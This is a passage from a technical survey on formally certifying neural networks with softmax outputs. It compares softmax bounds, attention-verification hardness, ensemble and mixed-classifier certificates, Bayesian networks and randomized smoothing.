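Their *log-sum-exp* (LSE) bounds take a different route to the same probability. They start from $\log p_1=-\log q$, bound the logarithm, and then exponentiate. The upper bound uses a chord of the exponential between $\log\underline p$ and $\log\overline p$:

$$U^{\text{LSE}}=\frac{\underline p\log\overline p-\overline p\log\underline p-(\overline p-\underline p)\log q}{\log\overline p-\log\underline p}.$$

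With two classes there is a single difference $v\in[a,b]$, and the lower bound is a weighted geometric mean of the two constant bounds:

$$L^{\text{LSE}}=\underline p^{\,(v-a)/(b-a)}\;\overline p^{\,(b-v)/(b-a)} .$$

With more classes, the lower bound becomes $e^{z_1}/\sum_k E_k(z_k)$, where $E_k$ is the chord of the exponential over the range of logit $k$. A variant called LSE* first subtracts the logit with the highest midpoint from all the others. The chords then mostly cover the flat part of the exponential, where they fit better, although the differences tend to have wider ranges.

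The following table gives the bounds for two classes whose logit difference ranges over $[-2,2]$, evaluated where the difference is 0 and the true probability is 0.5.

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| ER | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| LSE | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is worse than the constant one here. The tangent gives $q$ a lower bound of 1, although its true minimum is 1.135, and the second step uses that loose bound. In one set of synthetic tests by Wei and colleagues, the linear upper bound was at least ten times further from the true probability than the constant bound.

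They prove that, for any number of classes,

$$L^{\text{lin}}\le L^{\text{ER}}\le p_1\le U^{\text{LSE}}\le U^{\text{ER}}\le U^{\text{lin}} .$$

As functions of $q$, the two convex upper bounds have the same two endpoints. $U^{\text{ER}}$ is the straight line between them, while $U^{\text{LSE}}$ is a constant minus a multiple of $\log q$. Because $U^{\text{LSE}}$ is convex in $q$, it lies below the line and is the tighter bound.

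For two classes, $L^{\text{LSE}}$ is also at least as tight as $L^{\text{ER}}$, because $L^{\text{ER}}$ divides 1 by a weighted arithmetic mean of the smallest and largest $q$, while $L^{\text{LSE}}$ divides 1 by their geometric mean, which is never larger. In the table, these means are 4.76 and 3.09. With three or more classes, neither lower bound is always tighter. In the synthetic tests, LSE did better when the largest probability averaged below about 0.8, and LSE* did better when it averaged above about 0.9.

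Even the best bound in the table is far from optimal. A verifier can treat the two-class softmax as a sigmoid and bound that curve directly with straight lines. The tightest such lines give 0.47 and 0.53 at the same point, so most of the gap between 0.324 and 0.665 comes from splitting the softmax into steps.

### Results on attention

Bound propagation needs linear bounds, which Wei and colleagues obtain by taking a tangent plane to each convex bound at the midpoint of the logit box. Their method linearizes only once, after combining the steps of the softmax, whereas the older method replaces each step with a line and then combines the lines.

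They tested this on networks with *attention*, the central operation in a transformer. An attention layer divides its input into pieces called *tokens*, such as patches of an image. For each token, it computes a score for every other token, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to average information from all the tokens.

The experiment used the first 500 test images and three neural networks trained on adversarial examples to classify digits. The verifier used CROWN/DeepPoly-style bound propagation, and only the softmax bounds changed between runs. The table gives the share of images certified when each pixel may change by $6/256$ of its range.

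| Network (accuracy) | Linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 61.2% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 76.4% |
| Medium (98.2%) | 11.0% | 34.2% | 39.4% | 46.0% |
| Large (99%) | 1.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 11.6% |

With a better bound on the softmax, the same verifier certified about four times as many images on the medium network. Running all four bounds and accepting a proof from any of them helped only a little more. Over all networks and radii, this combination certified 2,628 of 4,500 cases, against 2,572 for LSE* alone.

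The gains were much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At the largest radius, the certified share rose from 26.4% with the linear bounds to 28.2% with LSE. At the smallest radius, all four bounds certified the same 68.8%. The benefit of a tighter softmax bound therefore depends heavily on the network.

### The exact minimum over a box of logits

All these methods bound each probability separately and combine the results afterwards. A verifier usually wants something more specific, namely a lower bound on one weighted sum of the probabilities. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this problem exactly:

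$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j\,p_j(z)\qquad\text{subject to } l_j\le z_j\le u_j ,$$

where the weights $c_j$ are fixed numbers. They first substitute $y_j=e^{z_j}$, which turns the sum into a ratio,

$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_jc_jy_j}{\sum_jy_j},\qquad e^{l_j}\le y_j\le e^{u_j}.$$

If all the variables except $y_i$ stay fixed, the ratio has the form $(c_iy_i+A)/(y_i+D)$. Its derivative has the same sign as $c_iD-A$, which doesn't depend on $y_i$. As $y_i$ increases, the ratio therefore only rises, only falls, or stays constant, so we can move $y_i$ to one end of its range without increasing the ratio. Doing this for each variable in turn leads to a corner of the box.

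Only $K+1$ of the box's $2^K$ corners need to be checked. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value of the ratio. Then $\sum_j(c_j-\rho)y_j$ is never negative on the box and equals zero at the minimizer, so the minimizer also minimizes this linear sum. Each term can be minimized separately, which puts a logit at its upper end if $c_j<\rho$ and at its lower end if $c_j>\rho$. If the logits are sorted by increasing weight, the solution therefore has the first $m$ at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, for some $m$ from 0 to $K$. Running totals make each of these candidates quick to evaluate.

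Take three logits that each range over $[0,1]$, with weights 0, 1 and 3. Each $y_j$ is then 1 or $e\approx2.718$ at a corner.

| Logits raised | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | $4/3\approx1.333$ |
| weight 0 | $4/(e+2)\approx0.848$ |
| weights 0 and 1 | $(e+3)/(2e+1)\approx0.888$ |
| all | $4/3\approx1.333$ |

The minimum is 0.848. The constant bounds give a lower bound of only $0.155+3\times0.155\approx0.62$, or 0.73 if the verifier also uses the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Whether to raise the middle logit depends on the rest of the problem. If the middle weight is 0.5 instead of 1, raising the logit gives 0.677 and lowering it gives 0.742, so the minimum now comes from raising it.

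No sound method that uses only the weights and the logit ranges can prove a higher bound, because some point in the box attains the minimum. A tighter bound requires information about how the logits vary together.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this method into a CROWN-style verifier called Vertex-CROWN and tested it on small attention networks for handwritten digits. In the experiment with the largest gain, the network only distinguished zeros from ones and divided each image into 16 tokens. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the images and Vertex-CROWN certified 77.8%. These percentages are averages over three trained networks and exclude images that the network misclassified before any pixels were changed. With all ten digits, the gain was smaller in absolute terms, from 3.3% to 12.9% for pixel changes of up to 0.02. At 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified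 only 1.2%.

Vertex-CROWN and CROWN differ in how they bound both the softmax and the information being averaged, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax bound. A cleaner test compared the exact minimum with the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues on synthetic problems with the same score ranges. With four tokens, the exact method certified 18.0% of the problems and the LSE bounds certified 12.8%. With 32 or more tokens, neither certified any.

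Vertex-CROWN had mixed results against stronger verifiers. On 24 small synthetic problems, it certified 15, while α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound search given 600 seconds per problem each certified 12. On a trained network with a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, α-CROWN certified 41.0% at a radius of 0.03 and Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%. At a radius of 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN certified 16.3%.

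When more nonlinear layers follow the attention layer, a combination of CROWN and Vertex-CROWN took about 1.1 seconds per image, ten times as long as CROWN alone. Most of that time went into computing the ranges and weights that the method needs, and almost none into sorting.

### A piecewise-linear softmax for exact solvers

Exact solvers such as Marabou need a piecewise-linear substitute for the softmax. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues needed a softmax in Marabou for *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) because the property they verify depends on a probability. They define a network as globally robust if, whenever its highest probability for an input exceeds a threshold, every input nearby gets the same class. The proof has to cover all pairs of nearby inputs, so the query contains two copies of the network.

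They write the softmax as a sigmoid of one logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others,

$$p_i=\sigma\Bigl(z_i-\log\sum_{j\ne i}e^{z_j}\Bigr),$$

and replace the log-sum-exp with a maximum, which Marabou supports. With $n$ classes, this lowers the term by at most $\log(n-1)$. If $g$ is the lead of $z_i$ over the largest rival, then

$$\sigma\bigl(g-\log(n-1)\bigr)\ \le\ p_i\ \le\ \sigma(g).$$

The paper prints a plus sign before $\log(n-1)$, but its inequalities and error formula both give a minus sign. The last step replaces the sigmoid with line segments that differ from it by at most $\delta$, which takes 35 segments when $\delta=0.005$.

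To find the worst error, let $m=e^{-g}$. The two sides of the inequality then differ by

$$\frac1{1+m}-\frac1{1+(n-1)m}=\frac{(n-2)\,m}{(1+m)\,(1+(n-1)m)},$$

which is largest at $m=1/\sqrt{n-1}$. Adding the error of the line segments on both sides gives the bound that Athavale and colleagues prove:

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}+2\delta .$$

The first term is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.5 for ten and 0.82 for 100. In the worst case for ten classes, the leading logit is ahead by about 1.1, and the enclosure allows any probability from 0.25 to 0.75. The error is smaller for confident predictions. With ten classes and an upper limit of 0.99, the lower limit is 0.917.

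The error depends on the number of classes and the lead. It does not shrink when the solver splits the input region, whereas the chord and tangent bounds tighten as the logit ranges narrow.

Athavale and colleagues say that their method suits networks with two to five outputs. They tested it on four datasets about people, such as credit applicants and law students, using networks of up to 50 neurons with two or three outputs. The credit network was globally robust wherever its confidence exceeded 0.75. For a three-class network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they asked whether changing only a person's ethnicity could change a confident prediction. They report that it cannot when confidence is above 0.999, but can when confidence is below 0.969. Proving the first result took almost three hours. Because of the approximation, the answer is unknown between those two values.

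### Is the softmax the obstacle in attention?

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi argue that softmax attention makes transformers hard to verify, because the softmax couples all the tokens and every relaxation of it loses precision. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that the softmax is easy to control and that the difficulty comes from the scores that go into it.

Ataei studies a single *attention head*, one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. The head turns the token that is collecting information into a *query*, and each token it reads from into a *key* and a *value*. The score of a token is the inner product of the query and its key. If all tokens may vary, each score multiplies two unknown vectors. The head's output along a chosen direction is

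$$\frac{\sum_je^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_je^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ is its value in that direction.

Bounds on the softmax itself need not loosen as the number of tokens grows. Ataei proves that if each score's range is at most $\Delta$ wide, each softmax weight stays within a factor of $e^\Delta$ of its value at the midpoint scores. If the scores can take any values in a box and the $h_j$ are fixed, Vertex-Softmax finds the exact worst case by sorting.

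The problem is NP-hard when each token can vary within a box, even with only two tokens whose values are fixed. Ataei proves this by a reduction from *maximum cut*, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In his construction, the output increases with the product $u^\top Qu'$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the changes to the query and to a key. Maximizing this product over two boxes would solve maximum cut. He also proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always bound the output to within $1/200$ of its range when the score between the two tokens varies over an interval whose length is between 1.12 and 2.

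If the query is fixed, the product of unknowns disappears and the exact worst case becomes efficiently computable for boxes and ellipsoids. The output can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_je^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)$$

can reach zero. With a fixed query, each term depends on a single token, so a solver can maximize the terms one by one and then search for the highest $\lambda$ that still works. The softmax is the same in both problems, which is strong evidence for Ataei's view of where the worst-case difficulty lies.

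His own certificate for the general case uses semidefinite programming to track products of weights and token changes. He tested it on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with five short texts. Each token's vector could move by up to a given percentage of its length, and he compared the certified worst case with the exact one or the worst output a search found. The table gives the median excess as a share of the range over which the output can move.

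| Size of change | Ranges only, all tokens vary | Semidefinite, all tokens vary | Semidefinite, query fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 32.2% | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 4.8% |

In the bottom two rows, the figures for varying queries include longer stretches of text than those for fixed queries, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable there. The pattern is still clear at 0.2% and 0.5%, where the texts match. Even for tiny changes, the range-based certificate is loose by about a fifth of the output's movement, because it lets a token have its most favourable value and its most favourable weight at the same time. Tracking value and weight together removes most of this looseness.

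Ataei reports that the semidefinite certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The software he used for those two methods already applies Wei and colleagues' convex bounds to the softmax. A large gap therefore remained even with a good softmax bound, although the comparison doesn't isolate how much of it comes from the query-key product.

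Part of the gap comes from bounding operations one at a time, which adds up their worst cases even if no single input reaches them all. GPT-2 small, for example, computes the variance of 768 numbers each time it normalizes a vector. Ataei calculates that, for changes within a ball, relaxing each coordinate separately overestimates the second-order part of this variance by a factor of 767.

Computation time limits the practical use of these results. One semidefinite certificate took a median of 22 seconds to compute for a head with five input tokens and 382 seconds for a head with 13. Each certificate also covers only a single head, and nobody has combined them into a robustness proof for a whole language model.

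The two positions are more compatible than they appear. The experiments with better softmax bounds show that the older relaxations made attention verifiers needlessly loose, and Ataei's proofs show that tighter bounds cannot make the worst case easy. Similarly, in a diagnostic test on tiny attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that solving the softmax part exactly raised the certified bound by 0.048 on average over the LSE bounds, but a gap of 0.205 remained. Most of that gap came from bounding the values separately from the weights.

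### A softmax at the output

The logits of an ordinary classifier come from an affine layer, so they contain no query-key product and Ataei's hardness proof does not apply to them. The sorting method still works, and it fits better here than in attention because the weights are exact. Comparing two superclasses gives weight 1 to every class in one group, $-1$ to every class in the other, and 0 to the rest. In attention, the weights are usually only bounds on quantities that vary with the input.

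The method still uses only a separate range for each logit, so it cannot recover the relationships between logits. For the toy network, it gives a minimum of $-0.42$ for $p_1-p_2$, while the true minimum is 0.05.

The efficient solution for a fixed query does not carry over either, because it relies on each score depending on its own token. All the logits of a classifier depend on the same pixels, and adding up their exponentials can then make verification hard even without ReLUs. To see this, take a graph and give the network one input $x_i\in[-1,1]$ for each vertex. For each edge between vertices $i$ and $j$, add two classes with logits $x_i-x_j$ and $x_j-x_i$, and put all these classes in one superclass. A single rival class has a constant logit $b$. The superclass wins when

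$$\sum_{\text{edges }ij}\bigl(e^{x_i-x_j}+e^{x_j-x_i}\bigr)>e^b .$$

The left side is convex, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box, where every $x_i$ is $1$ or $-1$. An edge then contributes 2 if its ends have the same sign and about 7.52 if they differ. Finding the largest total is the same as finding a maximum cut, so deciding whether the rival class always wins is NP-hard.

For a triangle, the best cut contains two of the three edges and the total is about 17.05. The rival is therefore safe if its logit is above 2.84. Comparing individual logits in the same network would only require linear programs, so the difficulty in this construction comes from the sum of exponentials. However, the number of classes has to grow with the graph. With only a few classes, the possible logit vectors of an affine network lie in a low-dimensional space, which makes the search much easier.

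## Certifying an aggregated decision without changing the model

A linear inequality can imply a soft-voting or superclass decision, although no finite set of linear inequalities is exactly equivalent to one. If a verifier proves such an inequality throughout the ball, it has also proved the decision there, and the softmax can stay in the model. If the inequality fails, the decision may still be robust, but proving that requires a less strict method.

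### Linear conditions that imply the decision

Suppose every member of an ensemble scores class $A$ above class $B$ at every input in the ball. The softmax preserves order, so $p_A^{(t)}>p_B^{(t)}$ for every member $t$, and an average of positive numbers is positive:

$$P_A-P_B=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_A^{(t)}-p_B^{(t)}\bigr)>0 .$$

This condition is *unanimity*. It involves only the ordinary margins of each member network, so any robustness verifier can check it one member at a time. With five members and ten classes, there are 45 margins per image, each checked on a single network. The proof also works for members with unequal weights.

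Unanimity fails if even one member scores $B$ higher at one input, however small the margin and however confident the other members are. Designers add members to make the ensemble more reliable, but an extra member can remove inputs from the certified set and never add any.

Superclasses have a similar condition. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the largest logits in groups $A$ and $B$, and let $|B|$ be the number of classes in $B$. If $M_A>M_B+\log|B|$, then

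$$\sum_{i\in A}e^{z_i}\ \ge\ e^{M_A}\ >\ |B|\,e^{M_B}\ \ge\ \sum_{j\in B}e^{z_j},$$

so $A$ has the larger summed probability. A counterexample to the condition is an input at which some class $j$ in $B$ satisfies $z_i\le z_j+\log|B|$ for every $i$ in $A$. VNN-LIB can express these comparisons once the user rounds $\log|B|$ up to a decimal number.

If a verifier uses only the largest logit in $A$ and the largest in $B$, no constant smaller than $\log|B|$ is safe, because all the logits in $B$ might be tied while the others in $A$ are negligible. In other cases, the condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose "wolf" has a logit of 5, one of 100 dog breeds has a logit of 1, and the other 99 breeds have logits of $-10$. The log-sum-exp of the breeds is about 1.002, almost 4 below the logit for "wolf", but the condition requires that logit to exceed $1+\log 100\approx5.6$.

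The condition also ignores how many classes $A$ contains. It fails for the three dog breeds with logits of 1 that together beat a wolf with a logit of 2. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so a second linear condition handles this case:

$$\frac1{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}z_i+\log|A|\ >\ M_B+\log|B| .$$

For the three breeds, the left side is $1+\log3\approx2.10$ and the right side is 2. If every member of an ensemble satisfies either condition, the averaged probabilities also favour $A$.

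### Adding up bounds on the members

A verifier can allow a member to dissent if it measures how strongly the member dissents. With two classes, a member with margin $d$ has a probability difference of

$$p_1-p_2=\sigma(d)-\sigma(-d)=\tanh(d/2),$$

which rises with $d$. The lower end of a margin interval therefore gives the smallest possible difference.

| Member | Margin interval | Smallest $p_1-p_2$ |
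|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[2,\,4]$ | $0.762$ |
| 2 | $[1,\,3]$ | $0.462$ |
| 3 | $[-0.5,\,1]$ | $-0.245$ |
| Sum | | $0.979$ |

Unanimity fails because the third member may predict class 2. The sum is still positive, so the aggregated decision is class 1 at every input in the ball, with a mean probability of at least 0.663.

The third member's interval is not needed. A difference between two probabilities is never below $-1$, and the first two members contribute at least 1.224, so class 1 wins whatever the third member outputs.

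With more classes, the margin between $A$ and $B$ no longer determines the difference in their probabilities, because other classes take a share of the total. Let $\ell_k$ be a proved lower bound on a member's margin $z_A-z_k$. Dividing the softmax through by $e^{z_A}$ gives

$$p_A-p_B=\frac{1-e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}{1+\sum_{k\ne A}e^{-(z_A-z_k)}}\ \ge\ \frac{1-e^{-\ell_B}}{1+\sum_{k\ne A}e^{-\ell_k}}\qquad(\ell_B\ge0).$$

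The inequality holds because, when $A$ is ahead of $B$, raising any margin raises the fraction. With three classes, if a member's margin is at least 2 over $B$ and at least 3 over the third class, its difference is at least 0.730. If $\ell_B$ is negative, $\tanh(\ell_B/2)$ is a valid lower bound, since other classes can only move the difference towards zero.

Bound propagation already computes the margin bounds $\ell_k$ when it checks ordinary robustness, so certifying the aggregated decision takes only arithmetic. An SMT solver returns only yes or no, so a user would have to repeat the query with different thresholds to find a usable $\ell_k$. Vertex-Softmax does the corresponding calculation when a verifier has a separate range for each logit instead of bounds on the margins.

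Adding separate bounds ignores the fact that all members see the same input. If $D_t(x)$ is member $t$'s probability difference, then

$$\min_x\sum_tD_t(x)\ \ge\ \sum_t\min_xD_t(x),$$

and the two sides are equal only if one input is the worst case for every member. Take two members with margins $0.5+2x$ and $0.5-2x$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$. Each margin can fall to $-1.5$, so the separate bounds are $-0.635$ each and sum to $-1.27$. But the first member reaches its minimum at $x=-1$ and the second at $x=1$. The margins add up to 1 at every input, so class 1 always wins, and the true minimum of the summed differences is 0.213.

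Bound propagation can preserve much of this relationship. On $[-1,1]$, the first member's difference is at least $0.098+0.75x$ and the second's is at least $0.098-0.75x$. If the verifier adds these two bounds before minimizing over $x$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the sum is at least 0.196, which proves the decision.

### A robust member that outweighs the rest

Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, a verifier can leave a member out of the analysis altogether. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, use this to combine two networks with different strengths. Training a network to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. They therefore mix the probabilities $h_i$ of a robust network with the probabilities $g_i$ of a standard, more accurate one:

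$$P_i=(1-\alpha)\,g_i+\alpha\,h_i .$$

Let $y$ be the robust network's predicted class at the original input and $j$ a rival. An attacker may have complete control over the standard network, but $g_y-g_j$ cannot fall below $-1$. Hence

$$P_y-P_j=(1-\alpha)(g_y-g_j)+\alpha(h_y-h_j)\ \ge\ -(1-\alpha)+\alpha(h_y-h_j),$$

which is positive whenever

$$h_y-h_j>\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

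With $\alpha=0.8$, the robust network needs a lead of more than 0.25 in probability throughout the ball. With $\alpha=0.5$, it would need a lead of more than 1, which is impossible. Bai and colleagues also show that this threshold cannot be lowered without further information about the standard network, because that network might assign probability 1 to the rival class.

The lead is a difference of probabilities, but a linear verifier can check it through the margin formula above. With $K$ classes, it is enough that all of the robust network's margins exceed

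$$\log\frac{1+(K-1)\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For ten classes and $\alpha=0.8$, this threshold is about 1.47, so the property to verify is $z_y-z_j>1.47$ for every rival class $j$. A tool that accepts only ReLU networks and linear properties can therefore certify this mixture without processing a softmax or loading the standard network.

The same argument gives a certified radius if each of the robust network's probabilities changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit, so the certificate holds for any distance less than $(m - \mu)/(2L)$, where $m$ is the original lead.

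The certificate proves that the mixture predicts the same class as the robust network, so any accuracy gained by adding the standard network comes from inputs that this argument does not certify. Certifying the mixture also requires a larger margin than certifying the robust network alone, so this method can never certify more images.

Mixing can still help in practice because, according to *MixedNUTS* (2024), robust classifiers are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The standard network can therefore overturn many of the robust network's mistakes, while the robust network's correct predictions are harder to overturn. The paper observed this difference in confidence only in robust classifiers.

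Bai and colleagues found that mixing probabilities gave a better balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images than mixing logits. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports 85.21% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy fell to 38.72% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with pixel changes of up to $8/255$. The second figure measures accuracy against these particular attacks, so it is not a certified accuracy. It also comes from a version that uses another network to adjust $\alpha$ for each input, while the certificate requires a fixed $\alpha$.

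### When a member fails

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a broken member also has a limited effect. Replacing one of $T$ members changes $P_A-P_B$ by at most $2/T$, because that member's difference can at worst go from 1 to $-1$. In an ensemble of five, a lead of more than 0.4 cannot be reversed by replacing any one member.

Kovács and colleagues measured leads of this kind in their digit ensembles, averaging the members' probabilities after the softmax. For ensembles of a small convolutional network called TinyCNN, the average lead over the runner-up was 0.968, which is 0.032 short of 1. A lead of 0.4 or less is at least 0.6 short, so at most about 5% of the predictions can have one. On at least 94% of the test images, therefore, replacing a single member could not have changed the answer. Consistent with this, replacing one member with a network trained without three of the digits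 lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points across all five architectures.

The paper's formal proofs cover only summed logits, although it presents them as guarantees for soft voting. One ensemble member can have unlimited influence on the sum, so an input that changes the decision under summed logits may not change it under soft voting.

The property also differs from local robustness because the solver looked for a disagreement between the intact and damaged ensembles on any input, not only on inputs close to a real image. For each type of damage, the researchers tested 50 ensembles with a limit of 20 minutes per query. Among the fully connected architectures, Marabou found a disagreement in most cases and proved in a few that none exists. The disagreements occurred on artificial inputs, and some were false alarms caused by a tolerance of 0.001 in the encoding.

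### Keeping the probabilities in the optimization problem

The methods so far use the softmax only to convert margins into probabilities at the end. A verifier can instead include the probabilities in the optimization problem, together with the relaxed network.

Qin and colleagues do this for a single network, with their limit on the expected distance between the predicted and true labels. They enclose each exponential in that limit between its chord and its tangents. Combined with the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs, these bounds give a linear program. With different weights on the exponentials, the same program can certify that one superclass beats another.

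They tested the distance condition on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. For pixel changes of up to $6/255$, the share of images proved to satisfy the condition was within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which an attack with 20 random starts found no violation. The relaxation therefore left very few true cases unproved. Solving the linear program took about 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters.

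This is good evidence that an output softmax doesn't have to make a certificate loose, but the network had been trained to be easy to verify and the chosen threshold was lenient. The distance between "airplane" and "cat" is 0.28 and the limit is 0.23, so the network can assign 80% probability to "cat" for a picture of an airplane and still satisfy the condition.

Products of probabilities are harder to certify. Qin and colleagues also considered a system that adds up several handwritten digits, and required the expected error of the sum to stay below 1. This expectation multiplies probabilities from different images. For changes of up to $2/255$, the appendix gives gaps between proof and attack of 4.2, 14.1 and 26.1 percentage points for two, three and four digits. The main text gives less than 1.5 points for two digits at the same radius, and Qin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.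 Both the appendix and the main text give much larger gaps at $6/255$, and the researchers suspect that the products cause them.

Clearing the denominators of a soft-voting ensemble would create similar products, with one factor from each member. Wei and colleagues avoid these products for ensembles of five networks by bounding each member's probabilities before averaging. Their optimization problem uses one set of input variables for all members, the triangle relaxation for the ReLUs, and linear or convex bounds for each member's softmax. The average is then a linear expression.

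Wei and colleagues bound two scores that measure how well the averaged probabilities predict the true label $y$, with lower values being better. The negative log-likelihood is $-\log P_y$, and the Brier score is $(1-P_y)^2+\sum_{k\ne y}P_k^2$. They replace each square in the Brier score with a chord to keep the problem tractable. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood over 100 images of handwritten digits. Each member of the small ensemble has two hidden layers of ten neurons. Each member of the larger one has three hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples.

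| Ensemble (score without changes) | Pixel change | Worst score found by attack | Upper bound, linear | Upper bound, LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.105) | 2/256 | 0.202 | 0.265 | 0.251 |
| Small (0.105) | 4/256 | 0.407 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
| Larger (0.0150) | 2/256 | 0.0196 | 0.0212 | 0.0210 |
| Larger (0.0150) | 4/256 | 0.0252 | 0.0339 | 0.0326 |
| Larger (0.0150) | 6/256 | 0.0325 | 0.0611 | 0.0585 |

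The convex bounds improved the result only slightly and took much longer, about 92 seconds per image for the small ensemble compared with 11 for the linear bounds. Wei and colleagues caution that they used a general-purpose solver, so the run times show only that the problems are solvable.

These figures bound uncertainty scores, but a low enough bound also certifies the predicted class. A class with a mean probability above one half has the highest mean probability, and $P_y>\tfrac12$ is the same as $-\log P_y<\log2\approx0.693$. For the larger ensemble at $6/256$, the bounds on the 100 images average 0.0585, so at most eight of them can reach 0.693, and the averaged softmax decision is provably correct throughout the box for at least 92 images. The small ensemble's average of 0.690 at $4/256$ guarantees this for only one image, though the true number may be much higher. To certify the class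 directly, a user could minimize $P_y-P_j$ for each rival class $j$ in the same optimization problem.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues analysed the five small networks separately and averaged the results, ignoring the fact that the networks share an input. The LSE* bound rose from 0.251 to 0.263 at $2/256$ and from 0.690 to 0.712 at $4/256$, while the time per image fell from 92 to 42 seconds. For this ensemble, the 3 to 5% loss of precision is small compared with the gap between the attack and the bound. Other ensembles could lose more precision, as the example with opposite margins shows.

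### Networks with random weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. It predicts the class with the highest expected softmax probability, so it resembles a soft-voting ensemble with infinitely many members.

According to Wei and colleagues, Berrada and colleagues' 2021 framework allows for uncertain inputs as well as random weights. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) explain in *BNN-DP* that the framework uses dual optimization and must solve non-convex problems for classification, which takes a lot of computation. The framework also requires bounded weights, while the usual choice, a Gaussian distribution, is unbounded.

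Adams and colleagues developed a method for Gaussian weights. It relies on the fact that once a layer's input is fixed, the values before the activation function are also Gaussian, with a known mean and variance. The verifier starts at the last layer and bounds the expected softmax as a function of the last hidden values. It then averages this bound over the previous layer's weights and continues backwards until it has bounds in terms of the network's input. The bounds at each layer are piecewise linear.

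To handle the softmax, the verifier finds a box that contains the logits with probability at least $q$. Let $l_k$ and $u_k$ be the ends of the box for class $k$. Inside the box, if $l_y>u_j$, class $y$ leads class $j$ by at least $(e^{l_y}-e^{u_j})/\sum_ke^{u_k}$. Outside the box it can trail by at most 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[p_y-p_j]\ \ge\ q\,\frac{e^{l_y}-e^{u_j}}{\sum_ke^{u_k}}-(1-q).$$

If two logits lie in $[4,5]$ and $[0,1]$ with probability 0.99, the expected lead is at least 0.33. This bound is loose because it uses the lowest value of $z_y$ in the numerator and the highest in the denominator, which gives a lead of 0.34 inside the box, although the true minimum there is 0.91.

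The guarantee covers the expected probabilities, but Adams and colleagues say that their method also applies to a finite ensemble, where the expectation is a weighted sum of ordinary networks.

They compared their method with Berrada and colleagues' on the average radius certified over 100 test images. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the new method certified a radius of 0.0150 and the older one at most 0.0102. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the radii were 0.0018 and 0.0009. The new method took 15 seconds on average and the older one more than 800. On convolutional networks, the older method certified larger radii, for example 0.00122 compared with 0.00065 on a network that classifies pictures of clothing.

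To run the older method, Adams and colleagues had to cut off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations, so its radii do not apply to the full Bayesian network. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, a cutoff at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the total probability. On the clothing images, their average times for fully connected networks, 22 and about 765 seconds, differ by a factor of 35, although they claim a speedup of around three orders of magnitude.

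## Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certificates, which need no linear decision

SMT solvers, mixed-integer solvers and bound propagation all trace the input through the network's weights using linear pieces or linear bounds. *Randomized smoothing* derives a guarantee from the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, without using the weights. *Lipschitz certificates* use the weights only to bound how fast the scores can change. Neither method needs the decision function to be linear in the logits, so both can certify averaged or summed probabilities.

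### Voting on noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any *base classifier* $f$ and build a new classifier $g$ from it. To classify $x$, the new classifier adds random noise to every pixel and returns the class that $f$ picks most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

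The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that $f$ assigns to the winning class, and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ predicts the same class at every input closer to $x$ than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

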